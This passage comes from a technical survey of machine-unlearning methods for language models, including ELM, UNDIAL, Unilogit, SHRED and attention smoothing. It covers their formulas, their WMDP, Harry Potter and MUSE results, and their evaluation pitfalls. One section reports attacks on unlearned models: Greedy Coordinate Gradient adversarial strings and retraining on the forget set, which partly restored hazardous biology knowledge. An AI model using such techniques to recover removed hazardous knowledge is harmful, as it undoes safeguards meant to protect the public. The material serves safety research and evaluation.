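The last bracket is the same for every passage, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. ELM's target multiplies the baseline probability by the classifier's ratio, raised to a power η:

target probability ∝ P(X) · [P(X | c₊) / P(X | c₋)]^η

Training needs a target for each token. Let b, e and n be the log-probabilities of the next token with no added prompt, with the expert prompt and with the novice prompt. Then

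target = b − η(e − n)

This comparison uses the same linear offset, with expert-primed predictions replacing those of the informed auxiliary model and novice-primed predictions replacing those of the clean one. For a single token, the ratio of novice to expert probability is the factor by which that token changes the odds that a novice wrote the passage. Applying the offset token by token only approximates applying it to whole passages, because it rescales the probabilities at each position without accounting for how each choice affects the text that follows.

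ELM grew out of a method for image generators that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues presented in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). The method aims to remove a concept, such as Van Gogh's style, from Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture step by step. A frozen copy of the model predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name and once without. The target is the prediction without the name, minus η times the change caused by adding the name. This has the same form as Eldan and Russinovich's first formula, with the prediction that uses the name replacing the reinforced model's prediction. The method doesn't need a collection of pictures because the model generates its own training examples from the name.

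The image experiments also showed that the choice of weights to train affects what the model forgets. Training only the layers that connect the picture to the prompt removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles almost untouched. Training the remaining layers also removed parts of his style from many other artists' work. That made it better suited to removing nudity, which can appear in pictures whose prompts never mention it.

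### What a strength of 500 does

The image method uses η = 1 by default, while ELM uses 500. *Obliviate* (2026), which applies a similar target to image models that generate pictures token by token, got the best balance on one model with η at about 2 to 3. On another model, stronger settings markedly reduced picture quality.

At that strength, the contrast nearly overrides the baseline prediction. A token that is 2% more likely under the novice prompt than under the expert prompt has its weight multiplied by 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. If the baseline model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the second overtakes the first once its ratio of novice to expert probability is about 0.9% higher than the first's.

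An example with invented probabilities for "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___" shows the effect.

| | Ron | Hermione | Sarah | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After the expert prompt | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| After the novice prompt | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| Novice divided by expert | 0.92 | 0.96 | 3.67 | 7.00 |
| Target, η = 1 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
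| Target, η = 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Target, η = 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A strength of 1 leaves most of the probability on the two friends. A strength of 500 gives all of it to "a", the token with the largest ratio, so the target is effectively a hard label. In a real vocabulary, the token with the largest ratio could easily be a stray fragment to which the baseline model assigns almost no probability.

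These numbers are deduced from the printed formula and would change if the released code includes a rescaling step or a cut-off for implausible tokens. The paper describes no such cut-off. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* filters its logits to avoid errors from the subtraction, even though its subtraction weights are only 0.5 and 0.75. Gandikota and colleagues say that ELM's text sometimes lacks coherence, and they suspect that their change to the probabilities is sometimes too aggressive.

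Under the recovery condition, a value of 500 is right only where switching between the two prompts changes the log-probability by 1/500 as much as learning the subject did. A difference that small may be more plausible than it sounds. ELM puts its prompts before extracts of up to 700 characters, and after several lines of technical prose, one sentence about the writer's expertise probably changes the model's next prediction very little. In the image method, by comparison, the name is often the main thing that determines what the model draws.

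The strength η therefore acts partly as a threshold for how large a difference between the two prompts must be to affect the target. When η is 500, a probability ratio of 1.002 between the prompts multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and smaller differences hardly matter. When η is 10,000, a ratio of 1.0001 has the same effect. This may explain why *CRISP* (2025) chose such different values when it tuned ELM for a comparison with its own unlearning method. It searched from 500 to 10,000 and chose 1,500 and 2,000 for the two subjects on one model, then 10,000 and 800 for the same subjects on another. Where the target is already close to a hard label, multiplying the strength by ten adds almost nothing, so the choice of strength mainly determines how many faint differences count.

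### Three losses and a small adapter

ELM trains its student on three losses at once. One of them, the erase loss, is the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and the target on text from the forget set. Only the frozen model receives the expert and novice prompts. The student receives just the passage, so it learns to match the target without being told to play a novice.

The retain loss works the same way on unrelated text, where the target is the original model's prediction. It keeps the student's predictions on that text close to the original model's.

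The fluency loss covers the text the student produces after it starts to answer. The erase loss applies to existing passages, and a student trained on it alone tends to produce gibberish when a prompt raises the forgotten subject. ELM therefore uses the target formula to generate new text after prompts from the forget set, and trains the student on that text. If this stage also used a strength of 500 with no cut-off, the generated text would probably be unreadable, so the code may well use a milder setting here, but the paper doesn't give a separate one.

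Before generating this text, ELM adds to the prompt a standard sentence that labels the concept harmful and continues with one of several paraphrases of "Let's change the topic to something more fun and interesting". This conflicts somewhat with the stated ideal of a model never trained on the concept, and it makes ELM's behaviour partly a trained evasion, like the refusals in TOFU.

Training changes only a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the model's weights. For a d × k weight matrix W, training adjusts a d × 4 matrix B and a 4 × k matrix A, whose product is added to W. The inner dimension, 4, is the rank. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, the adapter has 32,768 numbers to learn, compared with 16.8 million in W. The adapters are on layers 4 to 7 because earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in its early and middle layers, and a search by Gandikota and colleagues gave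 the best results there. The adapter file for Bau Lab's released model, *elm-zephyr-7b-beta*, is 5.25 megabytes, less than a two-thousandth of the size of a typical 7-billion-parameter model.

Using a small adapter limits the damage to general knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the layers with no limit on rank, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell to 25.4%, compared with 29.7% with the adapter. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, also fell further, to 45.2% compared with 56.6%. Among low-rank adapters, the exact rank made no clear difference. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) ran ELM at rank 64 for 800 steps, with eight short texts per step.

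### Results on hazardous subjects

The main tests use WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, on which random guessing scores 25%. ELM used 5,000 training extracts for biology and 1,000 for cybersecurity. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
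| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

The drop is large on every model, and general knowledge falls by 2 to 5 points. Biology accuracy stays about 4 to 9 points above chance across the models and is closest to chance on Mistral. Biology knowledge also took longer to remove during training, which Gandikota and colleagues think may reflect how much of it the models started with. Accuracy fell abruptly about halfway through training and then declined slowly.

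Average MMLU scores don't show which subjects lost accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues saw slightly larger drops on subjects close to the forgotten ones. *RippleBench* (2025) measured a Llama model's accuracy at eight stages of ELM training, on topics at increasing distances from the one removed. Accuracy on nearby topics dropped sharply in the early stages and then partly recovered. The retain loss may have caused some of this recovery, though *RippleBench* does not test that explanation.

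To measure fluency, Gandikota and colleagues had each unlearned model respond freely to the WMDP questions, then computed the perplexity of the responses under a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The main competing method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced along with WMDP. RMU trains the model to move its internal activations on hazardous text toward a random vector, and it sets no target for the output.

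| Model | Original perplexity | RMU | ELM | Biology score, RMU | Biology score, ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 29.9 | 15.3 | 33.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 46.2 | 32.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 49.4 | 33.3 |

ELM's text is far more predictable on the first two models, and RMU's is more predictable on the two Llama models. But RMU removed much less knowledge from the Llama models, so at least on the Instruct model its low perplexity may come from ordinary, well-informed answers. The comparison is fairest on Zephyr, because that RMU model came from RMU's inventors, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had to find RMU settings for the other models themselves. On Zephyr, the two methods are about equally effective at removing the targeted knowledge. RMU preserves slightly more general knowledge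 (57.5 on MMLU), and ELM's text is much more fluent.

The two largest models did not need the fluency loss. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.1, Llama3-70B's improved slightly from 4.8 to 4.3, and forgetting barely changed in either model. The change-of-subject sentence is therefore a repair for small models, and developers can leave it out of ELM when working with large ones.

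### The 2023 method on multiple-choice questions

Gandikota and colleagues also tested ELM on the Harry Potter novels. They used the chat version of Llama 2, as Eldan and Russinovich had, and downloaded the model that Microsoft released in 2023. They took the questions from an existing two-choice test and expanded them to four choices.

| | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
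| Original model | 66.4 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
| 2023 method | 58.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 | 3.4 |

The 2023 model lost only 8 of the 41 points that separated the original model from random guessing, even though it had almost stopped producing anything recognisable from the books on Eldan and Russinovich's own prompts. The two results are compatible. The training changed which word the model produces next in a story, making it less likely to write "Ron", for example. But a multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so the model needs only a slight preference for that answer to choose it.

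ELM removed 28 of the 41 points with less loss of general knowledge. This supports the method as a whole, but it is weak evidence on whether two prompts make a better contrast than a reinforced model does, because ELM also has a retain loss and trains on full distributions, while the 2023 recipe used single labels. It is also unclear how close 38.3 is to the score of a model that never trained on the books. Someone who hasn't read the books can still rule out some options, and no model has been retrained without the books to measure how often.

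### Which parts do the work

Gandikota and colleagues removed each loss in turn on Zephyr-7B to find out what it contributes. They also replaced the calculated target with random numbers, and the generated text in the fluency loss with unrelated Wikipedia excerpts.

| Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
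| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |
| Both random | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 9.5 |

(The paper's own ablation table has 77.2 for full ELM on cybersecurity, evidently a misprint for the 27.2 it reports elsewhere.)

Without the erase loss, the model answered the questions as well as it did before training, so training on text that changes the subject did not remove the knowledge. The erase loss causes essentially all of the forgetting. Without the retain loss, the model's accuracy fell to chance on everything, including MMLU.

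In the rows with a random target, the biology score was still 57.9, so the expert–novice comparison must contribute something beyond disruption. On cybersecurity, the random target lowered the score to 28.7, almost as low as the real target did. A low cybersecurity score is therefore weak evidence that the contrast found the right tokens. The original model knew less about cybersecurity, and weaker knowledge may be easier to disrupt.

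The last column casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of fluency. The version with both parts random has a lower perplexity than full ELM, but in the paper's example it repeats the meaningless string "crefactor" followed by a rising number, which scores well because repetition is easy to predict. The random-target version, whose output Gandikota and colleagues describe as incoherent, ties with full ELM. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but ELM's advantage over RMU on Zephyr is probably real because RMU's text was much less predictable.

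A separate search on Llama3-8B varied the weight of each loss. Removing the fluency loss lowered the biology score from 37% to 28% but raised perplexity from 7.9 to 22.3, so the fluency loss somewhat reduces forgetting. Weights above 1 also raised perplexity, to about 12, so the balance between the losses needs tuning.

### Looking for what remains

A model could answer questions badly while its activations still hold the answers. To check for this, Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the activations at one layer. On Zephyr-7B, the probes did little better than chance at every layer after either ELM or RMU. After a third method, RepNoise, which is designed to turn the activations for harmful text into random noise, the probes could still detect some cybersecurity knowledge. Linear probes can find only information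 that a weighted sum of the activations reveals.

ELM and RMU differ more clearly in the size of their activations. Both methods make the activations abnormal in the early layers when the model processes text from the forget set. With ELM they return to normal by the middle layers, while with RMU they stay abnormal to the end. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained with RMU write less well. The pattern would also fit the training, since ELM trains the model to match target predictions, and the later layers have to carry out ordinary prediction to produce them.

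They then attacked the model with automatic searches for strings of odd-looking tokens that make a model answer a prompt when added to it. One of these searches, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, succeeded against the original models within 200 steps but failed against ELM after more than 5,000. This rules out one easy way around the training. But the search steers toward a fixed opening phrase, so its failure is only weak evidence that other ways of asking would fail too.

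The most informative attack was to retrain the unlearned model on the forget set. Biology accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, and cybersecurity accuracy from 27.2% to 29.4%. The original scores were 64.4% and 44.3%, so retraining restored about 36% of the accuracy ELM had removed in biology and 13% in cybersecurity. Gandikota and colleagues describe this as a slight return of knowledge, which seems to understate the biology result. There was also no control to show how much of the gain was new learning, since a model that had never studied the subject would learn something from the same papers. ELM would have passed the test if such a model also gained 12 points in biology, whereas a gain of only 2 would mean that most of the improvement was old knowledge returning.

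### Two prompts or a second model

ELM's contrast takes less compute because it skips the separate round of training that produces a reinforced model. The frozen model runs three times on each passage, once without a priming prompt, once with an expert prompt and once with a novice prompt. The student is the same model plus an adapter, so switching the adapter off recovers the frozen model, and only one copy needs to be in memory. Tuning the strength uses up some of the saved compute. The strengths selected in *CRISP* differ by a factor of more than twelve between subjects on the same model, and testing each candidate value requires another training run.

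ELM's prompts need only a few keywords, whereas a reinforced model needs enough text to train on, and Eldan and Russinovich also needed a dictionary of substitute names. The difference in data is narrower in practice because ELM, unlike its image-generating predecessor, cannot work from a name alone and needs passages on which to apply its targets. For Harry Potter it used 3,000 extracts. At roughly four characters per token, that is about half a million tokens, or a sixth of the 2023 forget set.

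The two methods differ more in what the model must be able to recognise. Further training on a text shifts the predictions whether or not the text has a subject that anyone could name, but a prompt works only if the model connects the name in it with what it knows. No prompt could make a model write as an expert on the randomly chosen BBC articles used in MUSE as text to forget, on a private letter, or on a stranger's address that the model has memorised without associating it with any topic. For these, only the reinforced model of the two could work, even if it works badly.

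Prompts have the advantage when the knowledge is spread widely. Nobody could collect every web page that discusses Harry Potter, but a prompt that names him draws on whatever the model learned from those pages. For the same reason, ELM cannot easily make a model forget the novels while keeping what it learned from the encyclopedia article about them.

The developer has to choose both prompts carefully, because they determine what the contrast measures. Gandikota and colleagues mention on their project page that the second prompt can describe an expert in biology in general instead of a novice in the dangerous part of it. For Harry Potter, contrasting an expert with a novice measures how much the writer knows about him, while contrasting the same expert with an expert on children's fiction measures which books the writer is thinking of, and should not affect general literary vocabulary. The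 novice contrast relies on the model's ability to imitate someone who knows less than it does. It is also likely to pick up an expert's technical style along with the knowledge, because experts and novices write differently.

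## Which tokens are suppressed

Building a forgetting target requires choosing where in the text it should differ from the baseline model's prediction and which tokens it should make less likely there. At "Hello. My name is ___", where earlier words already reveal the name "Harry", the ideal target matches the baseline prediction. At "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___", it makes both friends' names less likely, including the one that does not come next in the text.

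Contrasting two sets of predictions determines both choices in one calculation. Some later methods use simpler rules without a second set of predictions, so comparing them with the contrastive method helps show what the second set adds.

### A labelled passage

Eldan and Russinovich print a short passage from the novels with the labels their method produced for it. In the scene, Harry, Ron and Hermione are looking for a small gold cup. Most function words stay the same, and the paper points out four words that change.

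| Token in the novel | Label |
|---|---|
| Ron | her |
| Harry | Jack |
| Ravenclaw (first piece) | the |
| wands | gaze |

"Jack" keeps the sentence grammatical and removes the link to the books. It is probably the baseline model's own guess at a common name, since the paper's sample list of substitutes replaces "Harry" with "Jon". "Her" fits because the sentence mentions Hermione. "The" replaces the first piece of "Ravenclaw", which is enough to keep the model from writing the name, though perhaps not from finishing it when a prompt supplies the beginning. "Gaze" is the most informative of the four labels because it replaces "wands", an ordinary English word that only the context ("They directed their ___") ties to a story about wizards. This shows that the method does more than remove a list of names.

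These labels come from the full method, which combines the contrast with name replacement, and the paper doesn't show their separate effects. Name replacement alone could explain "Jack". The contrast is more likely to have contributed to "gaze", because the altered text is still about magic and a model reading it might well predict "wands". This is an inference, since the paper doesn't print the scores.

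A label can also differ from the original token without that token having been suppressed. In the same passage, the label for "said" appears to be "exclaimed", a change unrelated to Harry Potter. Each label is the top-scoring token of a prediction, and a model's top prediction often differs from the word an author chose.

The trained model's probabilities also give some evidence that the suppression is selective. After the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the tokens "Div" and "Def", which probably begin the school subjects Divination and Defence Against the Dark Arts, fell from 0.08 and 0.05 to zero within 20 training steps, while the common word "magic" hardly changed. In a sentence about the pictures in a wizard newspaper, "moving" fell from 0.46 to 0.02 over 120 steps, while "in" rose from 0.23 to 0.70.

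### Style and register

The two sets of predictions differ in more than knowledge of the forget set. Further training on a novel raises the probability of anything that appears in it more often than the model predicted, including the author's stylistic habits and words common in dialogue-heavy stories. Suppose it raises "said" from 0.30 to 0.36 at some position. With an offset strength of 5, the target divides the weight of "said" by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so any unchanged alternative with a probability above 0.12 now ranks higher. The label could then become "exclaimed", although neither word reveals anything about the books.

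Kocher and colleagues found capital letters among the raised tokens, which is direct evidence from another setting that an offset can reflect style as well as knowledge. For the Potter novels this remains an inference, because Eldan and Russinovich did not count how many stylistic choices their offset lowered. The synthetic discussions and blog posts in their forget set may also have diluted the novels' style a little. Computing the offset on another author's boarding-school story would be one way to measure the effect, because most of the words it lowered there would reflect style rather than knowledge of Harry Potter.

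Expert and novice prompts have a similar problem with register. Someone writing as a medical expert is more likely than a novice to use "approximately" rather than "about", and "myocardial infarction" rather than "heart attack". At the offset strength of 500 that Gandikota and colleagues used, the formula divides a token's weight by about 145 if the token is just 1% more likely under the expert prompt, so the target can suppress a formal word as strongly as a dangerous fact. This too is an inference from the formula.

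### Rules that need only one set of predictions

The simplest alternative is to lower whatever token comes next in the text. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, subtract a fixed amount γ from the true token's logit, leave all the other logits alone, and train a student on the resulting distribution. If the model gave the true token a probability p, the target gives it

p · exp(−γ) / (1 − p + p · exp(−γ))

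and raises every other token by the same factor. Unlike gradient ascent, this has a definite end point. But it applies at every position, so with γ = 10 the target for "Harry" after "My name is" would fall from, say, 0.95 to 0.0009.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on passages that models in the GPT-Neo family are known to have memorised. The table gives results for the 125-million-parameter model. The extraction score measures how many three-token sequences the model reproduces. MAUVE measures how closely the model's writing resembles human text, and the best score is 1.

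| | Extraction | MAUVE | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.503 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.499 |
| Contrastive decoding, weaker setting | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.495 |
| Contrastive decoding, stronger setting | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.480 |

The fixed subtraction harmed the writing less than contrastive decoding with an auxiliary model, although contrastive decoding adjusts the output directly and has no student. At γ = 10 the writing was still noticeably worse, while scores on the general tests hardly changed. A variant that trains only on nouns and names gave a better balance between forgetting and writing quality, which suggests that suppressing function words causes part of the damage.

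In *Unilogit*, Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025) measured the KL divergence between UNDIAL's targets and a retrained model's predictions on 100 samples from the MUSE news articles. The divergence was higher than the unmodified model's and fell toward it as γ became smaller. Subtracting γ from the true token's logit therefore made the target a worse estimate of the generic prediction than leaving it unchanged, probably because the unmodified and retrained models already agree at most positions.

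Their own method, Unilogit, gives the true token the probability it would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens, setting the true token's probability to 1/V and solving for its logit gives

new logit = log( Σ exp(zᵢ) / (V − 1) )

where the sum covers all the other tokens. This amounts to UNDIAL with a different γ at each position:

γ = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(V − 1)

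With a vocabulary of 32,000, the subtraction is 9.5 for a token with probability 0.30 and 15.0 for one with probability 0.99, so well-memorised tokens are now suppressed too. Vasilev and colleagues tested Unilogit on a benchmark about famous people, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The score on questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 68.4 to 20.4, and the score on related subjects fell from 77.5 to 65.7. With UNDIAL, the first score never fell below 56.9. Unilogit still lowers the true token's logit at every position, and Vasilev and colleagues list this equal treatment of all tokens as a limitation.

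*SHRED*, from May 2026, is more selective about positions. It sorts the tokens in each passage by the probability the memorising model gives them and, by default, changes the target only at the half with the lowest probabilities. *SHRED* argues that names, dates and unusual events remain harder to predict than punctuation and stock phrases, even in a memorised text. At the other positions the student learns to keep the original prediction, so the method needs no separate retain set. On TOFU, changing the target at 50% to 75% of positions gave the best balance between forgetting and usefulness. Changing it at every position, which is close to UNDIAL, gave a worse balance.

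However, low probability is an imperfect sign of memorised content. A verb may have a probability of 0.2 because five verbs fit equally well, while "Ron" has a probability of 0.99 because the model has learned the books. The rule would change the verb and might leave "Ron" alone. One of the paper's examples may show this. An invented author was born on June 9, 1951, and after unlearning the model gave the date as March 25, 1951. The paper counts the fact as forgotten, but the year is still right, whereas the retrained model gave August 12, 1971.

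SHRED can suppress only what appears in the forget set. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Only 46% of the correct answers shared even one long keyword with the papers in the forget set. The researchers inspected five of these matches and found that four were coincidences. In one, "special" in a question about passwords matched "specially" in a document about graphics memory. This limit applies to some degree to any method that computes its targets on a fixed text.

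Attention smoothing chooses neither positions nor vocabulary items. Attention is the mechanism by which a model gathers information from earlier tokens. It compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier token, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, build a teacher by adding a temperature τ to this step:

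softmax(QKᵀ / (τ√d)) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key vector, and an ordinary model has τ = 1. A higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly. For example, scaled scores of 4, 2 and 0 give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at τ = 1, but 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11 at τ = 2.3, one of the settings in the paper.

Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the words of TOFU answers into factual tokens and function tokens such as "is" and "the". As the temperature rose, the loss increased much more sharply on factual tokens than on function tokens. Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 had the same selective effect. When the student had to forget 10% of the authors, its forgetting score rose from 3 to 79 out of 100, while its utility score fell only from 76 to 74. Negative preference optimization raised the forgetting score to 73 but lowered utility to 57.

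The experiment provides direct evidence that the teacher preserves grammar, but not that it preserves the right facts. Predicting "Harry" after "My name is" requires precise attention to a name a few words earlier, so smoothing probably weakens that prediction too.

### One answer in several wordings

Answers with several near-synonyms or spellings are a hard test for any of these rules, because lowering the probability of one can raise that of the next. Suppose the sentence is "He felt the scar on his ___", the novel continues with "forehead", and "brow" would reveal the same fact. The table uses invented probabilities and a vocabulary of four tokens, except that Unilogit's value assumes a vocabulary of normal size. The contrasts use log-probabilities and an offset strength of 5. In one version of the example, further training raises the probability of both words, and the four tokens have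 probabilities of 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. In the other, it raises only that of "forehead", and the probabilities are 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005.

| Target | forehead | brow | hand | arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| UNDIAL (γ = 10), Unilogit, or SHRED on the true token | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SHRED on the true token and likely alternatives | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
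| Linear contrast, both words raised | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Linear contrast, only "forehead" raised | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Clipped contrast, both words raised | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Clipped contrast, only "forehead" raised | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Every rule that lowers only the true token makes "brow" the most likely word. Dong and colleagues say that their method steers the model toward its second choice. The linear contrast lowers both the true token and "brow" if further training raises both. But if the forget set always uses one wording, as it usually does for a name, further training may raise only that wording, and the linear contrast then gives the same target as UNDIAL. The clipped offset, which raises no logit, keeps "forehead" the most likely word in both cases.

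SHRED's broader variant handles this example well. It removes the true token and the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. It works less well when the likely tokens are harmless. If a model assigns "the", "a" and "his" a combined probability of 0.92, the target removes all three and leaves only odd continuations. According to the paper, choosing between the two variants requires testing.

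Contrasting expert and novice prompts should suppress all the wordings of a fact together, because an expert is more likely than a novice to produce any of them. But if the prompts also differ in register, so that the expert prompt favours "myocardial infarction" and the novice prompt favours "heart attack", the contrast replaces the technical name with the everyday one and leaves the fact intact. Attention smoothing should weaken synonyms such as "forehead" and "brow" together, since both depend on the same earlier words, but Zare Zade and colleagues did not test synonyms separately.

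In real models, probability does move to the next-best answer, which Xu and colleagues call a seesaw effect. When a model had several likely candidates, negative preference optimization lowered the top token's probability and the second most likely token took its place. When one token dominated, the probability spread over random tokens instead.

Eldan and Russinovich's probabilities suggest that suppressing one answer can temporarily raise a related one. For the prompt about the headmaster, the baseline model put all its probability on the first pieces of "Dumbledore" and "McGonagall". After 20 steps the most likely token was "S", at 0.25, which may well be the start of "Snape", another teacher at the school. It fell to 0.05 by step 40 and later to zero. For the bank Gringotts, "Gr" fell from 0.76 to 0.01 in 20 steps while "G" rose from 0.02 to 0.24. "G" could begin the same name split differently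 or an unrelated word, and it still had 0.10 at the end. In the sentence about the scar, "brow" rose only to 0.03 before disappearing, and "hand" took most of the probability. The full method therefore worked fairly well here, but this may be due to name replacement.

Li and colleagues, who studied how unlearned answers return as paraphrases, propose lowering the probability of the alternatives as well. They build a label that mixes the true token with the model's own most likely tokens, then penalise the whole mixture. Another version samples complete answers that the model is confident about and adds them to the forget set. When a 1-billion-parameter model had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, the two versions scored 0.59 and 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, a small gain over the 0.58 for negative preference optimization. The retrained model scored 0.64. Their evidence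 concerns methods that penalise the true token without a fixed target, so it may not carry over to UNDIAL, which keeps the alternatives in their original proportions.

### Suppressing too much

If a model that never read the novels would give "Ron" a probability of 0.05 because it is a common name, Unilogit's 0.00003 and SHRED's zero are both far too low. An outsider who can compute the model's probabilities could notice that it assigns one text an unusually low probability and conclude that someone had removed that text. Rules that use a single set of predictions contain no information about the right value. A contrast can supply the right value for each token, but only if its offset is accurate.

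Vasilev and colleagues made a model forget 387 items listed by one seller on an online marketplace. The overlap between its completions and the real descriptions fell from 89.3 to 0.2, while the overlap for other sellers' items fell only from 80.8 to 78.2. They present this as a success, but the loss on the forgotten descriptions rose from 0.10 to 6.64. If that is an average per token, the typical token probability is about 0.0013, far too low for ordinary product descriptions that the model had merely never seen.

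The privacy-leakage score in MUSE measures this kind of error. It uses Min-K% Prob, a test that averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage. Suppressed names are among these tokens, so a few of them can give a whole passage an abnormal score. When Lee and colleagues ran the test on the retrained model, it barely distinguished the forget-set news articles from unseen ones, with an AUC of 0.47 (0.5 is chance).

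The table gives results on those articles. The figures come from several papers that ran the benchmark separately, so small differences mean little.

| | Word-for-word recall | Privacy leakage | Facts from retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Contrast with a reinforced model | 19.7 | 109.6 | 28.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
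| UNDIAL, γ = 8 | 40.8 | −99.8 | 48.6 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | −99.8 | 50.9 |
| SHRED | 20.2 | −12.2 | 38.9 |
| Attention smoothing | 8.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 |

Contrasting with a reinforced model leaves about as much recall of the text as the retrained model has, but its privacy score of 109.6 is close to the highest possible. That score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.985, so the model assigns almost every forgotten article a lower likelihood than almost every unseen one. Lee and colleagues' table labels this result as forgetting too little, but by their definition a positive score means forgetting too much. On the Potter books, the same contrast left most of the facts in place but still scored 56.5, so it had made the wording suspiciously unlikely. UCD, which compares against a clean model, scored 9.6 on the news articles.

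UNDIAL and Unilogit have the opposite fault here, because their students evidently did not reach the very low targets. Attention smoothing suppressed too much on the news articles and too little on the books, where its score was −52.3.

A score near zero doesn't prove that a method chose the right tokens. Gradient ascent scored 5.2, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything. In SHRED's training runs with small batches, the score rose steadily from about −100 through zero, so the result depends partly on when training stops. *GROM* (2026), which edits the model's weights once using a formula instead of a training loop, reports −3.8 on the news articles. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary widely depending on which passages the test uses, even between random samples.

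A stricter test examines one example at a time. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compares how likely an observed result would be if the model had unlearned the example with how likely it would be if the model had never seen it. Estimating these likelihoods requires models that unlearned the example and others trained without it, so the test takes much more computation than applying a single threshold to all passages.

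## Training a model on the targets

A student can fall well short of its target, as UNDIAL's and Unilogit's students did on the MUSE news articles. The outcome therefore also depends on how much of each target the student is trained on, which loss it minimises, and which weights it starts from.

### One token or the whole distribution

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich kept only the highest-scoring token at each position. For the sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, a hypothetical target distribution might assign 0.50 to "Sarah", 0.40 to "a" and 0.05 to each friend's name. Their method would reduce this to the single label "Sarah". Training on that label pushes the probability of "Sarah" toward 1, while training on the full distribution pushes it toward 0.50.

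The published probabilities show some of this sharpening. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "the" rose from 0.28 at step 80 to 0.57 at step 120. The familiarity score on completions had already reached its lowest value by step 80. Some predictions remain uncertain even with hard labels, probably because similar passages in the novels get different labels and the student averages over them. In the sentence about the headmaster, the two most likely tokens ended with probabilities of about 0.15 each.

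Hard labels do more harm when the offset is too weak. Suppose the target lowers "Ron" from 0.90 to 0.55 and gives "Sarah" 0.40. Used as a soft target, this removes more than a third of Ron's probability, but the hard label is still "Ron", the word in the novel, so the student is trained on the text it is supposed to forget. A clipped offset often leaves a memorised name as the most likely token, which may be one reason the comparison with a reinforced model achieved so little in 2023 without name replacement.

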